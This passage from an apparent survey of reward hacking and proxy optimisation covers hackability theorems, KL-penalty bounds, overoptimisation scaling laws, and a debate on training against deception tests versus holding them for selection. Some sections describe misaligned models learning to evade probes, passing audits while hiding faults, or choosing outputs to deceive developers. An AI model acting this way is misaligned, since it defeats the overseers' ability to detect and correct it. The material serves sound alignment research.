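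Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think it isn't in practice, partly because simulations have found true quality falling under light-tailed reward models. It isn't enough for the score to be right on average at every level of quality. They give an example in which mediocre systems have large errors that average zero and all other systems have none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre systems whose errors raised their scores. They say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score increases. The limit seems to be 1, the top of their mediocre range, but in either case higher scores eventually stop bringing higher expected true value.

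### Scores that leave something out

A judge may also ignore part of what developers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people want more of, but the score depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and all of them draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The optimiser keeps raising the score towards the highest level the resources allow.

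If the optimisation process settles on a final state, every attribute that the score omits is provably at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly without affecting the score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on an attribute it includes.

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. The true utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score counts only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The numbers below are one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

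| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser uses spare resources, and everyone benefits. Once these run out, it diverts resources from diversity and well-being, and true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

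Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either infeasible or undesirable. They show that true utility then falls below any chosen level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

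In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. He uses two non-negative attributes, x and y, with true utility x + y, a score of x alone, and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x leads to about (4.25, 0), which lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3) but raises it from 4 if the system starts at (2, 2), because y cannot fall below 0. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when utility has such a limit.

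Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the score then can't produce the best result, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the score then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), whereas compactness doesn't distinguish the two cases. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it explains, but a developer can use it to decide what to ask about. It also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not exact utilities.

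A developer may be able to answer that question without measuring anything. They can know that a grade ignores honesty, and judge that a model with no honesty would be worse than the current one, without knowing how honest the current one is. It is less clear that honesty competes with the graded qualities for a shared resource, since a confident wrong answer can be as long as a confident right one. If honesty doesn't lower the score, raising the score doesn't require reducing honesty. The theorem also describes only the final state, so it doesn't show how much tuning is too much.

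The remedies need far more information. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person gains if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, or if the person keeps revising the score to include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests, more modestly, stopping when true utility starts to fall, but grants that this is often hard to notice because the harm may be delayed or have another cause. A developer looking for a hidden disposition to deceive faces the same difficulty.

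### Scores that never mislead

A stricter requirement is that raising the score must never lower the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it an exact form. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_score(π) and J_true(π) be the average total score and true reward of a policy π. The two reward functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

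J_score(π) < J_score(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If the set contains no such pair, they are *unhackable*. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable score may be the same for a better policy and a worse one, but it is never higher for the worse one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice to clean or skip each room is fixed. If the robot can also choose at random, that score becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, then gets a higher average score than cleaning only the kitchen every day (0.1 against 0), but a lower true reward (0.1 against 1).

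In any environment with finitely many situations and actions, a score is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Average reward changes smoothly as a policy's action probabilities change, so when the score ties two policies of different true value, a slight change to the worse one can put it ahead on the score while it remains worse. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction.

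For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave alike. This result applies to a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model. But the theorem shows only that such a score exists, and the developer would need the true ranking of the ten versions to know whether the score in use is one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, an optimised one and a reference. In that case, checking that the score is unhackable means checking that the policy with the higher score isn't the worse of the two, which is the question the developer was using the score to answer.

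Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A hackable score can work well if tuning never reaches the pairs of policies that the score ranks wrongly, so the theorem doesn't imply that tuning will fail. But a developer can't get a guarantee from the score alone, and would have to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation.

### Stopping before the directions diverge

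*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) limits the optimisation. It describes each policy by how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Changing the policy raises a reward if the direction of the change is less than 90° from that reward's direction.

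If the score and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight along the score's direction raises both. Eventually the path meets a face and has to turn to follow it. Suppose the true reward points 60° to the left of the score, and the face turns the path 50° to the right. The path is now 50° from the score, which keeps rising, and 110° from the true reward, which starts to fall.

The stopping rule guards against the worst case. If the developer knows that the two directions are at most θ apart, tuning should stop when the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the score's direction. In the example the limit is 30°, so the developer stops at the face. The rule can also stop tuning too early. If the true reward had pointed 60° to the right, it would have been only 10° from the new path, and the developer would have missed a real gain by stopping.

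This rule requires a bound on θ before tuning starts, and θ compares the score with the true reward across every situation and action. Unlike Neth's suggestion, it doesn't require the developer to notice that true quality is falling. Developers could use labelled examples to estimate θ for a quality that people can judge, but not for a disposition that no one can label. A language model also has far too many possible situations for anyone to calculate the shape of the space.

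The rule is still needed even when the angle between the two rewards is small. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching a goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can try again. The score also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment the agent spends at a stepping stone on the way. Staying at the stepping stone therefore earns the best average score but the worst true result, although the two rewards point in nearly the same direction.

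### Scores that track quality on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a condition that developers have a better chance of checking. They call a score an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as a model before tuning. They count a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive.

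Their theorem limits how far the true reward can fall behind. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the score has risen by 1. If χ² is also 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

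The formula suggests maximising the score minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the score's standard deviation. Leaving the base policy unchanged gives a bound of zero, so the policy with the best bound can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee any improvement. Improvement is hard to certify when the correlation is weak. The score gain, measured in standard deviations, can never exceed √χ², and when r is 0.3 it has to reach about 95% of that maximum before the bound becomes positive.

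The choice of distance measure matters because χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when a model starts doing something it used to do very rarely. In both of the earlier examples with huge, rare errors, χ² is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08 in one and 0.00015 in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the situations they reach as well as by their individual actions. In their simulation of diabetes care, slightly lower insulin doses lead over time to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons give the same result.

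They tested these penalties in five environments, and in all five, optimising the score without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's. In the language-model test, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, the model tuned without a penalty 9.16, the one with a KL penalty 16.81 and the one with a χ² penalty 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs. For each method, the researchers also report the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A developer who couldn't see the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way, and so shouldn't expect to match these figures, which show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve.

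The developer needs r to use the theorem. People could estimate it for factual accuracy by checking a sample of the base model's answers. Estimating it for a disposition to mislead would require labels for intent, and no one has reliable ones. A sample could also give a high r but miss a rare fault entirely, although the theorem would still hold if r were correct for all of the base model's behaviour.

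Staying close to the base model also helps only if the score is reasonably accurate for the outputs that model usually produces. Wahi's second paper compares two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9, in an artificial problem with five possible outputs and an initial average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. With it, unrestricted optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while a restricted method ends at 0.60. The other proxy gives its largest bonus to an output that is already common. With that proxy, the restricted method reaches a score of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04, because it can exploit the error without moving far from the base model.

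The effect of an error thus depends on which outputs it affects as well as on its size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula in which errors among the best outputs do by far the most damage, because tuning with a KL penalty weights outputs exponentially by their score. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall near a poor output that scores above the model's current average, even if that output does not outscore the best one. In both cases, a developer would need to know the true quality of particular outputs to tell which kind of error the score has.

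### How much information a safe score needs

Developers who can't check a score's errors might hope to remove them with more and better feedback. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much feedback this would take for an extremely capable agent. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values achieved by two baseline agents. The first acts with no knowledge of its environment and is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.

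Their theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the score must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) · D(threshold ‖ arbitrary goal)

*Attainability* is the highest average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one whose chance of heads equals the threshold and one whose chance is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The bound divides by attainability because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the score must identify enough good outcomes for at least one to be available.

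Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable in more than one environment in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 4 billion such choices.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals, of millions or billions of terabytes, reasoning that a full description of one outcome might take terabytes. This is questionable because, by their own account, D reflects the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long its description is.

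The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Real judges generalise, so the researchers extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same reward. They argue that a group may be as hard to attain as a single outcome, but this relies on the special assumption that either all of a group's outcomes are attainable or none are. If a broad group contained many different outcomes, an agent could probably reach at least one of them in most environments, and the bound would then be small. Nobody has measured attainability or the value of arbitrary goals for a real system, and measuring that value would require the true reward.

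One proposed remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. A theorem shows that however little information the score contains, there is a score and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better than acting with no knowledge, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are better than others. The theorem gives no way to find that level, and a developer who set it too high would still see the score rise, as it would at the right level.

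## Arguments about training on a test or keeping it for selection

Suppose a company has a test that catches most deceptive models but not all of them. The company could penalise a model for failing the test throughout training, or it could run the test only after training and discard any model that fails. Both policies favour models that pass. Since March 2025, alignment researchers have debated an argument that the two differ in kind, not just in degree, and that a developer with a good test should keep it for selection. The argument is based on elementary probability, and most of the dispute is about its assumptions.

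### What a pass is worth when the developer discards failures

The developer in the argument has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, which here means one without the hidden fault. Only one idea in ten works. This 10% is the *base rate*, the share of models from a training method that are free of the fault before any testing. 90% of aligned models pass the developer's test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and tests it once at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea.

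For 100 models trained this way, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 18 | 82 | 100 |

A pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs to get one that passes.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and is easier to recalculate with different numbers. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that an aligned model passes divided by the chance that a misaligned one does, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the odds that the model is aligned before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they end at 9 to 9, which is a 50% chance that the model is aligned.

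This step follows from the assumptions. Discarding one model does not affect the next, so a model that passes on the sixth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first.

### What penalising failure might do

Now suppose the developer changes the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce, so that it includes a penalty for failing the test. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The argument assumes that, for any model that fails the test, some small change to its parameters would make it pass without changing whether it is aligned.

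The penalty might then make the 81 failing misaligned models and the single failing aligned model pass without changing whether any of them is aligned. All 100 models would pass and 10 would be aligned, so a model that passed would still have a 10% chance of being aligned. Similarly, a recruiter can learn about applicants' French by surprising them with a phrase to translate, but if the phrase is printed in the job advertisement, anyone can look it up.

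This step is a conjecture about gradient descent, and Bayes' rule does not support it. Even if a passing misaligned model is nearby, where training goes also depends on how the rest of the loss scores that model against the failing one. If the penalty for failing the test is 1 unit and the ordinary objective favours the failing model by 10, the penalty may change very little. If the ordinary objective scores them equally, a small penalty could be enough to hide the fault. The outcome also depends on whether training can easily reach an aligned model, and whether the penalty acts early enough to send training somewhere else entirely.

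The table shows how many failing misaligned models training would have to make aligned to match selection. Suppose the penalty makes every model pass and has no effect on the nine misaligned models that passed anyway. To match selection's 50%, it would have to make 40 of the 81 failing misaligned models aligned, or about half. Training would take one run instead of 5.6. Nobody has a general estimate of the share that training would make aligned, and it probably varies with the test and the training method.

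### More tests, fewer good ideas

A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 9 again. The chance that a model passing both is aligned rises to 90%. Only 9% of models pass both, so the average number of runs needed to find one rises to about 11.

The 90% figure depends heavily on the two tests being independent. If every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at 50%. If half of them pass the second, the chance is about 64%. Two judges that both overrate confident phrasing would be closer to these cases than to the 90% case.

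Selection is also of little use when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. With a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. Passing three independent tests with the original accuracy would raise it from 1% to 88%, but the developer would need about 121 runs on average to find a model that passed all three.

### When the attempts are not independent

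The calculation assumes that each new idea has an independent 10% chance of working. A real company's ideas come from the same people, rely on similar data, and may differ only in a few settings. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the pass comes after one failure, and to about 1% after two, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work.

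A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a passing model, whether or not alignment is easy. Averaged over all cases, that model has a 10% chance of being aligned, so the test doesn't help unless the developer treats early failures as a reason to stop. The test is more useful when the correlation is weaker. If it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do, the base rate is still 10%, but retraining until a model passes gives about a 35% chance that the model is aligned.

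Developers also seldom choose ideas at random. They look at which attempts scored well and try more like them, usually aiming for the highest score they can get. Some researchers recommend using a good test this way on models nobody intends to release, to learn which ideas to drop. Whether this helps depends on the kind of errors the test makes.

Suppose that 10 ideas out of 100 produce aligned models, which pass 90% of the time. Another 9 produce misaligned models that always pass, and the remaining 81 produce misaligned models that always fail. If a developer trains one model from a random idea and it passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But a developer who tries every idea many times and keeps the one with the highest pass rate will choose one of the 9 misaligned ideas that always pass, so the chance falls to zero. If every misaligned idea instead passed one time in ten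 by luck, the same search would soon find the aligned ideas. Wahi's prompt search ran into a consistent error when it settled on a preamble that the judge reliably scored highly.

Defenders of selection point out that machine-learning engineers routinely choose among models by their scores on validation data, and that overfitting to this data is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data. This argument is fair for ordinary accuracy but weaker for tests of deception, where one trick might work on every item.

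### Training can change the base rate

One reply to the argument accepts Bayes' rule and applies it to both policies. However the developer trains the model, the odds after a pass are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and training on the test can change both factors. It probably makes the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. Some possible combinations are:

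| Use of the test | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, with no repair | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, with much repair | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Training, with some repair | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Training that makes the test misleading | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the third case every model passes, so the test has become useless, but the result is still better than selection alone. In the last case, misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. This could happen if the test rewards models for confessing few mistakes, because an honest model with minor flaws would confess them and a deceptive one would not.

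Training early on an imperfect test might raise the base rate of aligned models. A weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so training may improve its score most easily by making it behave well. If its dispositions then persist as it becomes more capable, the finished model is more likely to be aligned, even though any model could pass the test by then. The argument's weak point is its assumption that dispositions persist, which the reply doesn't support with measurements.

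Selection may also require more training runs than a developer can afford. A developer limited to three runs has a 55% chance of getting no model that passes the test, and must then either stop or release a model that failed, which has about a 1% chance of being aligned. Training on the test avoids that choice, but perhaps only by hiding the failure.

The reply is right that neither policy is always better. But a developer can't tell the second case in the table from the third, because almost every model passes in both, even though a model has a 10% chance of being aligned in one and a 60% chance in the other. Selection has a milder form of this problem. The developer in the original argument would see 18% of models pass, but would see the same result if no model were aligned and the test wrongly passed 18% of them. Under either policy, the developer has to get the base rate from another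 source.

Kalai proposes one such source in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. The developer would run the whole training process in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic data and simulated actors, and a program would check for whatever failure the developer had defined. The share of environments without a failure would estimate how reliable the process is. Kalai acknowledges that this would be expensive, and the estimate would apply to real models only if they fail in much the same way as the simulated ones.

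### The case against relying on the signal

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, objects to training on feedback in general, not only to training on deception tests. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that training on feedback breaks this cycle because it rewards systems for problems that people fail to see. He compares it to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before.

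He therefore calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods, although he expects it to fix some problems in the short run. He also considers the objection that organisations create such incentives all the time and have survived. He answers that human organisations' mistakes have so far been too weak to wipe out humanity.

Wentworth's objection applies more strongly to the penalty than to random retraining. When 82 out of 100 models fail under random retraining, the developer can see that the ideas mostly don't work. The developer loses that warning under the penalty, because all 100 might pass. But a developer who responds to each failure with a change designed to get the next model through is doing what Wentworth fears, even if the test is never part of the training loss. Another problem he raises affects both policies equally, because no test reveals a danger that nobody thought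 to test for. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and its owner never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He does not give the proportion, which determines whether training beats selection in the worked example. He also argues that a strategically aware AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive its developers. If every misaligned model could do this, the likelihood ratio of a behavioural test would be 1, and keeping the test out of training would not help.

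One answer to Wentworth is that the division between faults that engineers can see and faults that they can't isn't fixed. Researchers can build better tests and study failures in weaker models or simulations where mistakes do little harm. Fields also differ in how quickly and clearly they get feedback, so iteration may partly work even where it doesn't work well. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully iterate towards one that is fully *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction. The paper still argues that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and probably fail.

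### Training on what happens inside the model

Many safety researchers think developers should use *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computations, only to check models and never to train them. Goodfire has drawn criticism for planning to guide training with it. Nanda, who helped catalogue the difficulties of testing deception detectors, defends research on this use of interpretability in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but does not claim that companies should adopt it now.

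Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy. By convention, developers train on a model's behaviour, regard training on its written reasoning as dangerous, and mostly leave its internals alone. He sees no principled reason to treat internals as uniquely off limits. Some qualities may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it recognised that it was in training.

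Nanda thinks training against a probe is more likely to work when the model also has an acceptable way to do the task. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable method is to learn. If the model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to withstand a great deal of optimisation pressure. He therefore expects these methods to be most useful for steering a model between two ways of generalising from the same training data.

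Training against a frozen probe may teach the model to represent deception in a form that this probe misses, but the developer can probably fit a new probe afterwards and use it as a check. Refitting the probe during training, for example every hundred steps, blocks each evasion as it appears. Nanda expects this to change behaviour more effectively, which fits the earlier experiments on harmful requests, where only refitting made the answers less harmful. But refitting also puts much more pressure on the model to represent deception in a form that no probe can read, and he thinks the developer would eventually be unable to check for it with a new probe.

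A commenter doubted that refitting the probe adds a new kind of risk. The commenter argued that if a new probe could still read a model's representations after they shifted once, the next shift will probably be readable too. Nanda replied that the extra pressure comes from repeating the process. His reply seems plausible, since refitting removes only the evasions that a new probe can detect, but neither side offered measurements. They also didn't settle how much harder a probe is to defeat when the model receives only the probe's score as a reward and no gradient passes through the probe.

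### Keeping one test back

Bronson Schoen, responding to Nanda, says it is important to keep a detector that played no part in training. A model's internal computation leads to its written reasoning, which leads to its behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for problems in the reasoning, and then in the internals. If the developer trains directly on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the developer has no earlier stage to check, and the model may have learned to hide the problem in its internals.

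Schoen also expects companies to use any technique that improves their products until someone shows that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour. This worries him because he thinks companies should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda agrees that researchers should find out whether a technique has this effect, but says that "internals" covers many methods. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or one for a different concept might still work. He also considers it an open question whether interpretability is good enough to be a final test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

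A developer with two tests can train on one and keep the other for selection. Suppose the tests are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 9, and training on the first raises the base rate of aligned models from 10% to 30% but makes that test useless. A model that passes the second test then has a 79% chance of being aligned, and getting a passing model takes about three runs on average. Keeping both tests for selection would raise the chance to 90%, but would take about 11 runs. Training on both would beat the mixed policy only if it raised the base rate above 79%. If the tests share blind spots, however, training on the first could reduce the second's likelihood ratio to, say, 2, and the mixed policy's 79% chance would fall to 46%.

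Some researchers would nevertheless train on many strong and varied tests at once. They hope that a trick that fools one test will usually fail another, making good behaviour the easiest way to pass them all. They note that developers already train models on proxies and that current models seem fairly well aligned in most settings. They also prefer targeted corrections to simple penalties. For example, when a detector finds misbehaviour, a language model could describe it and state a general principle that it broke, and the developer could then train the misbehaving model to reason from that principle. They are more willing to train this way against careless work and reward hacking than against scheming. They say that if developers catch a model scheming, it is probably better not to release it.

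Critics reply that the developer would need a held-out test to know whether the training had produced good behaviour or well-hidden misbehaviour. Supporters agree that held-out tests are valuable but doubt that they are always essential. They say parents don't avoid teaching children good behaviour in some situations just to have a fair test of the rest of their upbringing. The analogy explains why someone might accept losing a test, but the developer would still lack the missing evidence about the model.

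Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan between random retraining and training on the tests. Developers would audit a model with many largely independent methods at several points in training. After a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier version, change the training and try again. The essay acknowledges that each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. It considers it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent audits could run thousands of rounds without much damage, but with only two or three such audits, even a handful of rounds could be too many if they are unlucky.

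If six audits are independent and each misses one misaligned model in ten, only one such model in a million passes them all, and a thousand misaligned attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing one that does. With two audits, five attempts have about a 5% chance. These figures leave out the main danger, that a repair chosen to remove a warning sign may also make the next model better at evading several audits at once. The essay suggests testing for shared weaknesses by asking researchers who know every audit to build a misaligned model that can pass them all. The audits need work if the researchers succeed, but a failed attempt is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

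The results of a held-out test also have to persuade the people who would lose out if a model were discarded. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that a suspicious probe reading is unlikely to persuade them without bad behaviour they can understand. It suggests using such readings to find inputs on which the model visibly misbehaves. It also thinks researchers could use a robust enough detector to develop repairs, by iterating against it or even training on it. A commenter asked whether iterating against a detector differs in any important way from optimising against it. The probability argument implies that it does when each attempt is an independent draw, but that the difference shrinks as developers use each result to choose the next attempt.

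## Simulations in which a second model stands in for the truth

In the usual simulation of tuning by a proxy score, a large reward model, called the *gold reward model*, replaces human judgement, and its score for an answer counts as that answer's true quality.

The rest of the simulation copies ordinary RLHF. A language model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these preferences without access to the gold scores. The researchers then optimise against the proxy while tracking both scores.

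Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because the measurements they wanted would have taken too many human labels. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and set aside a tenth of them to check the proxies' accuracy. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the two scores move in opposite directions.

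### Best-of-n and the two curves

Gao and colleagues optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which doesn't change the model's parameters. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n still changes the distribution of answers that users see, and there is a formula for how much. Suppose u is an answer's percentile when all possible answers are ranked by proxy score. The model's ordinary answers have a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, for which log u averages −1/n, so

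KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 for two candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Wahi points out that it is an upper bound. A model that always gave the same answer, for instance, would have a divergence of zero however many candidates it wrote.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score's gain over the starting model:

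best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the rate of improvement before the proxy's errors matter much, and β is how quickly those errors reduce that rate. For a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10. A developer who could see only the proxy score would prefer the system at d = 10 to the one at d = 5, even though the system at d = 10 is no better than the model they started with.

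These constants are only for illustration, since best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidates per prompt to reach d = 5. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for a similar rise in the proxy score, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The reinforcement learning curve also falls more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at about d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12.2, 2.7 times as far, whereas the best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak.

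Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several to describe their data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran the experiment at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Only two sizes of language model were compared, and the larger one gained less but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation. If the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the gain increases by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would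 raise the gain at d = 12.2 from zero to about 6.8. They did not test this prediction, and they say it must fail once the rounds become short enough.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard.

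### Why gains grow with the square root of the distance

The gold score rises roughly in proportion to d early in both curves. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no tuning method could do much better under fairly simple assumptions. In its model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting model picks answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The tuned model can use preference data, but its KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed K.

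The proof needs one general inequality. Let Q be the starting model's distribution over outcomes and P the tuned model's. For any quantity f,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[eᶠ]

Let Q\* be Q reweighted in proportion to eᶠ. The inequality holds because its right-hand side minus its left-hand side equals the KL divergence of P from Q\*, which is never negative.

Now let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The average of f under P is t times the tuned model's gain. Under Q the reward is Gaussian, for which log E_Q[eᶠ] = t²σ²/2. So

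t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives t = √(2K)/σ. Each term then equals σ√(K/2), and together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

If σ is 1, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2, and a divergence of 8 allows at most 4. The argument doesn't involve the proxy, so the limit applies even to a developer who knew every gold score.

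### How far a given amount of data can take a model

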